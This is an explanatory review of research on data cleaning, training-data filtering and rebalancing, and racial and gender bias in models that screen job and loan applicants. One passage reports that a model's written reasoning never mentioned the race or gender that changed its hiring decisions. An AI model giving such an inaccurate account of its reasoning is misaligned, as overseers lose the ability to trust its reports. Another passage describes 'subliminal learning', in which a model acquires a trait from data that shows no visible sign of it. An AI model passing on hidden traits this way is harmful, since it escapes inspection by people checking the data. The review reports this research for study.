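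Rules for finding outliers can flag correct records as errors because the people they describe are unusual. If most loan applicants work full time, for example, the software may replace a part-time worker's correct income with a typical full-time one. The detection rule that did the most harm in these tests also flagged a large share of records, many of them probably correct.

Guha and colleagues had no verified version of the data, so they could not tell how many repairs were correct. They also measured the gaps between groups against labels that may be biased. But in 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, type of error and fairness measure, at least one repair technique did not widen the gap. A developer who compares how several techniques affect each group can therefore usually avoid widening the gap.

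*Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 ways of handling missing values across 29,736 tests. None was best for every pattern of missing data, and choosing one often meant trading off accuracy, fairness and stability. The paper points out that filling in missing values can itself make decisions inconsistent. If someone applies twice for the same job without stating a salary, the software may fill in a very different figure each time, which may lead the employer to different decisions.

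*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) describes a harsher test that used a search to find especially damaging errors. When wrong labels or biased selection could affect up to 25 per cent of a dataset of employees, every cleaning technique tested left the model with an AUC below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Ordinary errors should do less damage, but the result shows that cleaning can fail badly when errors have a pattern.

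Developers can also consider fairness when they clean data. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) presents a method that takes gaps between groups into account when correcting labels. The method recovered the original labels better than the other label-correction methods tested. It also left the groups' shares of favourable labels closest to equal, which is an improvement only if the groups' true rates are similar.

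### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even with carefully cleaned data, similarly accurate models can disagree about some people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 people in four groups of 25, one for each combination of two yes-or-no features. The correct label is positive for people with exactly one of the features. A linear model, which adds up points for each feature and applies a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four such models are each right about 75 people, but each is wrong about a different group, so every person's prediction depends on which model is used.

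Marx and colleagues then looked for the same problem in eight real datasets about reoffending and missed court dates. For each dataset, they found the most accurate linear model, then searched for others with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. In the Compas data on rearrest, switching from the most accurate model to one of these others would change the prediction for 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, at least one of the other models gave a different prediction from the most accurate one. Across the eight datasets, the share of people with such conflicting predictions ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

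The choice of model can affect one racial group more than another. In the Compas data on violent crime, it could change the prediction for 72.9 per cent of Black defendants and 37.2 per cent of White defendants. Looking for the fairest model may not narrow the choice to one. When Marx and colleagues searched competing models for the smallest racial gap in accuracy in the rearrest data, 102 were nearly tied.

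Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. The share of predictions that change therefore cannot exceed

2 × the best model's error rate + the extra error allowed

With one extra point allowed, the limit is 61 per cent when the error rate is 30 per cent and 11 per cent when it is 5 per cent. Curated data can therefore reduce this kind of inconsistency if it makes the labels easier to predict. But predictable labels can still be unfair. If a lender's staff had always followed the same prejudiced rule, a model could reproduce it perfectly, and any equally accurate model would make the same decisions.

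Marx and colleagues' rival models all learned from the same records. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead tested how much predictions change when the records vary slightly. They drew 101 random samples from the Compas training data and trained a random forest on each. For every person in the test data, they then calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree:

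self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that predict each outcome. The result is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. About half the people scored below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority in each of their cases. For nearly a quarter of people, the models were almost evenly split, so a court using just one model would in effect be deciding these cases at random.

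In the Compas data, self-consistency was almost identical across racial groups. In the Adult census data, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

Taking a majority vote across models makes decisions more consistent for people on whom most models agree. Suppose each model has a 60 per cent chance of refusing someone. If the models vary independently, a majority of 101 models will refuse that person about 98 per cent of the time. But if the chance is 50 per cent, the vote is still equally likely to go either way.

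Cooper and colleagues let the system abstain whenever self-consistency fell below 0.75. In the Adult data, the error rate was 8 per cent for the people it decided about, compared with 17 per cent for a typical single model on everyone. For the people it set aside, the error rate would have been close to 40 per cent. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates also fell, from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points. But abstaining left many cases undecided, which in the Compas data would have included almost half of all defendants.

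Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets show little unfairness once the variation between models is averaged out, even without bias correction. This is a good reason to distrust fairness results based on one or two models, but it is weaker evidence that the decisions are fair, because they measured the gaps against the recorded labels and left out the people set aside. If a caseworker decides for those people, the hardest cases are again subject to human inconsistency. As Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, the models can also all agree and be wrong, just as all five loan officers marked down the same applicant.

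### Changing one person's race or sex

Collier exposed the bias at St George's by changing an applicant's sex and race and leaving everything else the same. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of test in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*. They try different combinations of a person's protected attributes, keep the other features fixed, and count how many distinct levels of score the model produces. A model that ignored protected attributes would always produce one level. If a model gave four versions of a person scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.55 and 0.90, they might count three, treating 0.20 and 0.21 as the same level.

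Their program first finds a case in which a protected attribute changes the result, then searches nearby for the case with the most levels. They applied it to 18 neural networks, 12 of which used the Adult census data. They then added curated examples of unequal treatment to each network's training data, retrained the network, and searched again.

| Change after retraining | Fell | No change | Rose |
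|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases of unequal treatment found | 12 networks | 0 | 6 networks |
| Most levels of score in a single case | 4 networks | 8 networks | 6 networks |

Akash and colleagues report that retraining reduced the number of cases but "often" made the worst one worse. Their figures support a weaker claim. The worst case became worse in a third of the networks, and only three networks had both fewer cases and a worse extreme. In the clearest example, the number of cases fell from 1,608 to 264 while the most levels in a single case rose from six to nine. The program generates these cases itself, so they do not show how many real applicants a network would treat unequally.

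Retraining may have created new problems because it changes a network's decisions about everyone, not just the people in the added examples. Akash and colleagues also left the networks unchanged and added simple rules that block automatic decisions where unequal treatment is likely. This limited the worst case best in two-thirds of the networks.

Four of the same researchers developed this approach further in *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which reports that such rules reduced unequal decisions in neural networks by 40 to 70 per cent, more than retraining did. Their test also adjusts features that depend on a protected attribute. For example, when it changes a person's sex, it also changes "husband" to "wife". Without this step, a model could pass the test by ignoring sex and relying on family role.

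### The same refusal everywhere

Consistency is harmful when many institutions make the same mistake. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, a creditworthy person who applies to all ten has about a one in ten million chance of being refused by every lender. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in five. Each lender's error rate is the same in both situations, so none of them could discover the problem by testing its own decisions.

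Sharing data can have a similar effect even if every lender builds its own model. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people than if their errors were unrelated. A popular curated dataset could therefore spread its omissions and its curators' judgements to every institution that uses it.

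Commercial products also make overlapping mistakes. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested systems that classify text, images and speech. They found that for some people, every available product gave the wrong classification. When one product improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom another product already classified correctly.

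Lenders could reduce this risk by choosing different models of similar accuracy, so that an applicant whom one lender misjudges still has a chance with another. Identical applicants would then get different decisions from different lenders, as they do now from different loan officers. But each lender could still treat its own applicants consistently.

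## Filtering and rebalancing the data of language and image models

The text and images that developers use to pretrain large models are among the most widely shared training data. Corrections that work on tables, such as a bank's loan records, are hard to apply to a collection of web pages, which has no row for each applicant and no column for the outcome.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict words. Given "The nurse picked up ___ bag", it estimates a probability for each word that could fill the gap, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the writer's word more probable. The words in the text serve as the labels, so if most nurses in the text are women, the model learns to give "her" a higher probability than "his", even though nobody has labelled anyone as a nurse or a woman.

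Kamiran and Calders counted each combination of sex and decision to reweight job applications, but web text rarely records either. A page may mention several groups in passing and reveal its writer's background only through dialect, if at all. Developers therefore have to use software to guess which passages concern which group. They must also decide what to treat as the outcome, such as an insult or an occupation.

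The quantity of text is another obstacle. As Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) note in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Testing a correction to the data means pretraining a new model, and even BERT, an older and much smaller language model, takes more than 500 hours to pretrain on a graphics processor (GPU). Most researchers have therefore tried to correct models that others have already trained.

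### Controlled tests on small models

Trhlik and colleagues reduced the computing needed for such tests by pretraining a BERT-like model on only 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Each run took just over 30 GPU hours. The text included children's books, subtitles, transcribed speech and Wikipedia articles. Male terms appeared in it twice as often as female ones, and detection software labelled 3.39 per cent of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers changed the text in several ways and trained a new model on each version.

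They measured bias with pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. The table compares each version with the original text.

| Change to the training text | Effect on bias | Effect on language skills |
|---|---|---|
| Delete toxic sentences | Clear fall | Slightly worse |
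| Delete as many non-toxic sentences | No comparable fall | Slightly worse |
| Have another language model rewrite toxic sentences | Small fall | Slightly better |
| Add copies of sentences with the gender swapped | Clear fall | Slower learning, nearly normal by the end |
| Add as many duplicates of random sentences | Small fall | Same loss as with swapped copies |
| Randomly replace references to race and gender | Larger fall than with swapped copies | Slightly better |

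The second and fifth rows are controls. More capable models tend to have higher bias scores (the correlation is 0.83 among nine small models and 0.75 among 16 standard ones), so a correction could seem to reduce bias merely by making a model worse at language. The controls reduced language ability about as much as the corrections did but reduced bias much less, which is good evidence that toxic text and gender imbalance both contribute to stereotypes.

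The controls were imperfect because toxic sentences may mention women and minorities more often than other sentences do, so deleting them may have reduced bias partly by removing those mentions. Scores on sentence pairs are also a poor guide to how a model behaves in a practical task, such as ranking job applicants. Results from a small model may not apply to a modern chatbot, although the small model and BERT responded similarly to a few corrections made after pretraining.

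### What filters remove

Developers mostly filter text with a word list or a classifier. With a word list, they delete every sentence or document that contains a listed word, whatever the context. To use a classifier, they train a model on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, then score new text with it and delete whatever scores above a threshold.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on samples of web pages containing about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

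| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and the classifier removed proportionally more mentions of women, but they added very little to the shortage of women already in the data. Women made up 21.5 per cent of the mentions before filtering and 21.2 per cent after filtering with the list of sexual words, which had the largest effect of the three filters.

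The last two filters, which are meant to select well-written pages, removed more mentions of men. They cannot replace a toxicity filter. The Reddit-based filter kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69 per cent of those that the word lists and classifiers had flagged as harmful.

Filters can produce odd results even when their average effects are small. The phrases that most often triggered the slur list included "married to" and "of white". Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed pornographic actors, so the filters' designers intended some of the extra removals.

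A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers more groups. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures for women and men were 61.4 and 47.3 per cent. These percentages do not show what share of all sentences about each group the list flagged.

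Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, A and B. The filters flag 100 sentences about group A, 50 of them because of the word list, and 60 about group B, 45 of them because of the list. The audit measures the list's share of each group's flagged sentences, which is 50 per cent for group A and 75 per cent for group B. But the list flags 0.50 per cent of all sentences about group A and only 0.45 per cent of those about group B. The audit therefore shows which filter tends to flag text about each group, but not which group loses the most text.

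Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences from the audit and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters had flagged, including a description of how to examine a wart. The true rate of mistaken flags could be lower, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and other moderation software disagreed.

### Filters and dialect

The largest measured disparity is between dialects of English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a popular collection of web pages. Its compilers had deleted every page containing a word from a list originally written to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. Using software to guess each page's dialect, Dodge and colleagues found that this filter had removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English,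 but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English.

Only about 31 per cent of the deleted pages were on mainly sexual topics, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. In a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people, 22 per cent of those with the word "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with the word "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the pages that remained after filtering. Its share before filtering, calculated from the removal rates, was about 0.11 per cent. A better filter would have kept many of the removed pages in the dialect, but it would still have been very rare in the data.

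Classifiers can have the same fault as word lists. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic by fine-tuning it on harmless comments and by steering or screening its output in several ways. All these methods depended on comments that people had labelled, and the labels were biased. Annotators who did not know African American English often mistook it for abuse. Many abusive comments also attacked minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" became associated with toxicity.

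Xu and colleagues measured the damage using perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the words people wrote. One steering method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. These tests did not involve filtering before pretraining, but a filter that uses a classifier trained on the same kind of labels would probably delete the same kind of harmless text.

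### Repairing the gap that a filter leaves

OpenAI had to correct a side effect of this kind when it built the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the classifiers' thresholds low to avoid missing any, and the filtering removed about 5 per cent of the data, mostly harmless pictures.

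The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI suggests that the original data contained more sexualised images of women than of men, and that the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentions both possible causes again for the next version.

To see the filters' effect, the company trained an earlier generator, GLIDE, with and without them. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. The change is surprisingly large, because if "man" and "woman" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48 per cent of their combined uses afterwards. Either the filters removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model amplified a small imbalance.

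OpenAI corrected the problem by reweighting the remaining data. In its example, a filter removes half the pictures of cats and three-quarters of the pictures of dogs, so counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the original balance.

Real pictures do not fall into two neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. The weight for each picture was

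weight = P(unfiltered) ÷ P(filtered)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The classifier must not be too accurate, because a perfect one would identify exactly which pictures the filter rejects, and those are no longer available to reweight. A less accurate one identifies broad types of picture that the filter has made scarcer, and gives more weight to the remaining pictures of those types.

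With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1 per cent of their original values. GLIDE's output also moved much closer to that of the model trained on unfiltered data. This is good evidence that reweighting can undo the harm a filter causes. It was meant only to undo that harm, and the unfiltered model already favoured male chief executives.

### Adding swapped sentences

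Counterfactual augmentation is meant to correct gender imbalance in the original text. Software copies each sentence that contains gendered words, swaps those words for their counterparts in the copy, and keeps both versions. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of "the guy programmed at his computer", which becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". That study used such pairs to continue training existing models.

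Suppose a collection has 900 sentences that link "engineer" with a male word and 100 that link it with a female one. Adding a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped creates 100 more male and 900 more female examples, so each total rises to 1,000. "Engineer" then no longer helps to predict gender in these sentences. The method needs only a list of word pairs, not a record of who wrote the text or whom it describes.

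In tests by Trhlik and colleagues, the swapped copies made the training text about 59 per cent longer. They compared all their models after the same number of training steps, so the model given the longer text was trained on each original sentence only about 63 per cent as often. This probably explains why it learned more slowly, since duplicating random sentences had the same effect. They got the same result when they repeated the swapping experiment with different random starting points.

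Simply swapping gendered words can produce nonsense. "He" should not replace "she" in a sentence about giving birth, and "her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him". Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, warn that training on unrealistic copies can weaken a model's command of language. Their version adds context to the swapped sentences and discards those that the model itself rates as poor. They report that this method reduces bias without weakening the model's command of language. However, a biased model may rate a sentence as poor because it contradicts a stereotype, which would remove the most useful examples.

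The last method in the table of small-model tests rewrites passages instead of adding copies of them. A language model changes the race or gender of a person in each passage to one chosen at random, so "a Black woman" might become "an Asian man". Trhlik and colleagues suggest that this worked better than swapping because it covered race as well as gender and produced more varied sentences. It also kept the text about the same length, so no training time went to extra copies.

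### Balancing pictures and captions

An image collection can be unbalanced because one group appears more often than another, or because groups appear equally often but in different roles. For example, a collection might have 500 pictures of men, including 50 pilots, and 500 of women, including 10 pilots, so that 10 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women are pilots. If a developer removes 40 male pilots and 40 women who are not pilots, each group has 460 pictures, including 10 pilots, and neither imbalance remains.

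Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, automated this for many occupations at once. Their program estimates a weight for each picture and uses the weights to select about 90 per cent of the pictures. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. Most versions trained on a billion examples.

Balancing reduced both kinds of bias, but they behaved differently. To test for the first kind, the researchers asked the models whether "man" or "woman" better described varied pictures, most of which gave no reason to prefer either. A model's preference depended mainly on the data it was trained on last. Switching to balanced data for the final 10 per cent of training was enough to change that preference substantially.

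Links between gender and occupation changed only gradually, in proportion to the share of training that used balanced data. Whether that data came first or last made little difference. A developer can therefore fine-tune a model to correct a general preference for one gender, but should balance the data from the start to weaken occupational stereotypes.

The researchers also tried removing the link between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases, which might be proxies for occupations. This further reduced the general preference for one gender but left occupational stereotypes worse than balancing alone did. The program probably could not satisfy all the requirements at once, so the added ones weakened its control over occupations.

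A larger test used a newer type of model, better-matched captions and ten billion examples. The researchers showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. The table shows the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Source of the test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
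|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Most of the bias remained after balancing the data. On the FairFace pictures, the model chose one gender for its most stereotyped occupation about 69 per cent of the time before balancing and about 65 per cent afterwards. The balanced data in this test included the extra requirements about objects, so simpler balancing might have worked better.

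The effect on quality was mixed too. In the smaller tests, balancing made the models better at classifying objects but worse at finding the right caption for a picture. Balancing had removed many pictures of people, who are rare in the classification tests but common in the caption tests. In the larger test, both abilities improved slightly. On one standard test, the right caption was among the model's top five choices for 87.1 per cent of pictures, up from 86.0 per cent.

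### Traces that survive the edit

Older research on word vectors helps explain why bias can remain after an apparently successful correction. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he", and corrected it by removing the component along that line from the vectors of words that should be neutral.

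In a simplified example, each word's vector has only two numbers, and the first is the word's position on the gender line. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.7) and "captain" is (0.5, −0.7). Setting the first number to zero makes all three words neutral by the official measure, but the second number still puts "nurse" close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found this pattern in real vectors. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used a program to sort them into two clusters without using those labels. The table shows how often the clusters matched the words' original bias. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

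| Method of correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the gender component from finished vectors | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Train the vectors to keep gender in one number, then drop it | 100% | 85.6% |

A model that screens résumés could therefore still learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés, even if none of them is close to "he". The remaining gender information is hard to remove because much of it is part of the words' ordinary meaning. For example, nurses and receptionists have things in common besides the gender of most people in those jobs. Swapping pronouns in the training text has a similar limit, since it leaves the rest of each sentence unchanged.

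In more recent experiments described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes adopted the obsession. A filter for offensive or biased words would find nothing to remove from such data.

The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models from Alibaba and Google. Researchers disagree about how widely it applies. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A fondness for cats is also much simpler than a prejudice about job applicants. Still, the experiments show that a model can pick up a trait from its training data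 even when inspection finds no visible sign of that trait.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Developers can predict fairly accurately how much more data and computing power will improve a language model's general performance, but they have no such method for bias. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that there is currently no theory for determining which change to the training data will produce a desired behaviour.

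One example is an image generator that should show women in each occupation as often as they hold that job in the United States. If women make up 30 per cent of an occupation, it is not enough for them to appear in 30 per cent of the training pictures of that occupation, because models can exaggerate or otherwise alter the proportions in their data. No known training method reliably produces the intended result. Later fine-tuning may change the proportions again, and training on text or images generated by other models may add further biases.

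The experiments above mostly support this argument, although they allow some rough predictions. Balancing gender and occupation usually weakens the link between them, but nobody could have calculated in advance that one model's largest gap would fall from 38.8 points to 29.9 rather than to zero. Even the direction of the effect can be surprising, as when breaking the link between gender and objects strengthened occupational stereotypes. For now, a developer has to make the change, train a model and measure the result. Small models make this practical, but Trhlik and colleagues recommend them only for finding promising corrections, which developers must then test again on full-size models.

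## Decisions about people made by language models

An employer can paste a résumé into a chatbot and ask whether to interview the applicant, without supplying any records of past hiring. The answer then depends on the text the chatbot was trained on, which other people wrote for other purposes, and on later training that the employer usually cannot inspect.

### How a text predictor comes to judge applicants

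Suppose the prompt contains a job description and a résumé and ends with "Answer yes or no". The model calculates a probability for each possible next word. If "yes" gets 0.52 and "no" gets 0.48, the applicant gets an interview. If a different name at the top of the same résumé lowers "yes" to 0.49, the applicant doesn't.

An employer can instead fine-tune a model on its own records to sort applicants into categories. A third option is an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers. The employer ranks résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description.

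Data can influence the decision at four stages:

- In pretraining, the model learns which names, dialects and jobs tend to appear together.
- In instruction and preference training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, known as human feedback. This can teach it to avoid insulting a group.
- In task fine-tuning, the model learns from labelled cases, such as an employer's past decisions.
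- The prompt adds a job advertisement, instructions and sometimes a few solved examples. These change the answer but not the model's weights.

### Whether bias removed before fine-tuning stays removed

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tests the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes from pretraining carry over into later decisions. If they do, a developer could correct them once for every user. The study used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to flag toxic comments in a set of almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

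Before fine-tuning for the first task, they removed a gender component from RoBERTa's word vectors. This weakened the model's gender stereotypes as intended, but made almost no difference to its bias after fine-tuning. No matter how strong the correction was, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". They also fine-tuned a version with random weights and no pretraining. Its gender gaps across the 28 occupations closely matched those of the pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93), so the biographies alone were enough to produce the pattern.

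In a statistical comparison of all the versions, a 10 per cent rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in women's true positive rate relative to men's. The change in that relative rate was only 0.5 per cent with a large cut in the pretrained model's stereotypes.

Yet correcting the fine-tuning data didn't work either. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation barely changed the gaps, perhaps because the biographies still described men and women in different words. In the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues found that deleting all mentions of groups such as gay people from the fine-tuning data removed the original pattern of bias only if the model had no pretraining. The pretrained model classified even the single word "gay" as toxic. A model can learn the same prejudice from either pretraining or fine-tuning,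 so removing it from one may achieve little while it remains in the other.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned models on one task while trying to reduce bias, then on another without trying to, and found that some of the reduction in bias carried over. Corrections made through further training may therefore last better than those made to word vectors.

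Many users now only prompt a language model and don't train it further, so no new data overrides what it has already learned. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested prompting on four larger models, with 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and contain "he" or "she". For 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model linked the job to "he" than to "she", first using the model's raw word probabilities and then using its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

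The pattern also mostly persisted after instruction training. The average gap fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B.

These correlations show that the pattern of bias survives prompting, but they don't show whether the gaps shrink, because the correlation would still be 1 if prompting halved every gap. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average gap from 22 points to 10. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared existing models without changing their pretraining, and they make no claim about cause. Their results are consistent with those of Steed and colleagues if fine-tuning on a task can overwrite old associations but prompting mostly cannot.

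### Prejudice triggered by dialect

A model may respond to how people write even if nobody mentions their race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models short texts in African American English and standardised American English. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into the standardised dialect. The researchers asked the models about the writer's character, what jobs would suit the writer, and whether the writer was guilty in an imaginary trial.

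The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When told only that the writer was accused of a crime, they favoured conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 62.1 per cent for the standard dialect. When told that the writer had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for the standard dialect. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same stereotypes, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot explain the results. Because no court would decide a case on one tweet, the experiment is better evidence that the prejudice exists than of how much it would affect a real trial.

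Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group, but barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, when only dialect indicated race. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more prejudice based on dialect.

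The researchers suggest that the prejudice came from web text, which includes mockery of African American English, and that filters and human feedback remove only open racism. This is plausible, but they did not retrain a model on different text to check. Training on human feedback may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that reward models, which developers use to score answers during this training, often give lower scores to text in African American English.

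### Résumés that differ only in a name

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. The study put different names on the same résumés and examined the 10 per cent that best matched each job. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 per cent. They favoured men's names in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. They favoured White men's names over Black men's in every test.

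These percentages show how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. The result also depended on the choice of names. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. The original names are closer to what an employer would receive, but equally common names are better for separating the effect of race from that of familiarity. A model that responds to familiarity can still disadvantage Black applicants, but the cause would be the rarity of their names in its training text rather than hostile descriptions of them.

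More recent chatbots often favour Black or female job applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was associated with Black or White people, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large US employers. The other 13, released from 2024 to April 2026, either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of those tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on race or gender.

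An audit that reports only the gap between groups would miss the applicants whose names decided the outcome. The gap in Llama 3.1 8B was only 3.01 points, but changing the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. By calculation, about 2,180 of these changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so most of them cancelled out.

Other tests have also found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes one in which nearly all 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. In another, seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry.

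### Realistic job details

Many bias tests use short, artificial prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed that telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated the gaps between groups in such tests. They then kept the instruction but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

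When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants for interviews at a rate 6 to 9 percentage points higher than White applicants with the same résumés. Across all the tests, race or gender gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black or female applicants. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent. A stricter standard may put more applicants near the cutoff, where a name can change the decision.

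The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted an apparent cause, the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds. The models' explanations didn't reveal the cause either. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, race or gender changed the model's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning for those decisions never mentioned either.

Removing names from résumés did not eliminate bias. On anonymised résumés, several models favoured applicants with a link to the historically Black Howard University or Morehouse College over those with a link to Georgetown or Emory. By contrast, Derek Mobley, whose résumé also lists Morehouse, alleges in the Workday case that such clues count against him. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that language models could still infer sociocultural background from de-identified résumés, and did so perfectly when the clues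 were prominent.

### Mortgage applications from different neighbourhoods

Lending tests have found gaps that disadvantage minorities. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They copied each application, keeping the income, debts and loan the same but changing the neighbourhood to a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents and its relative income, which they matched closely between the two versions.

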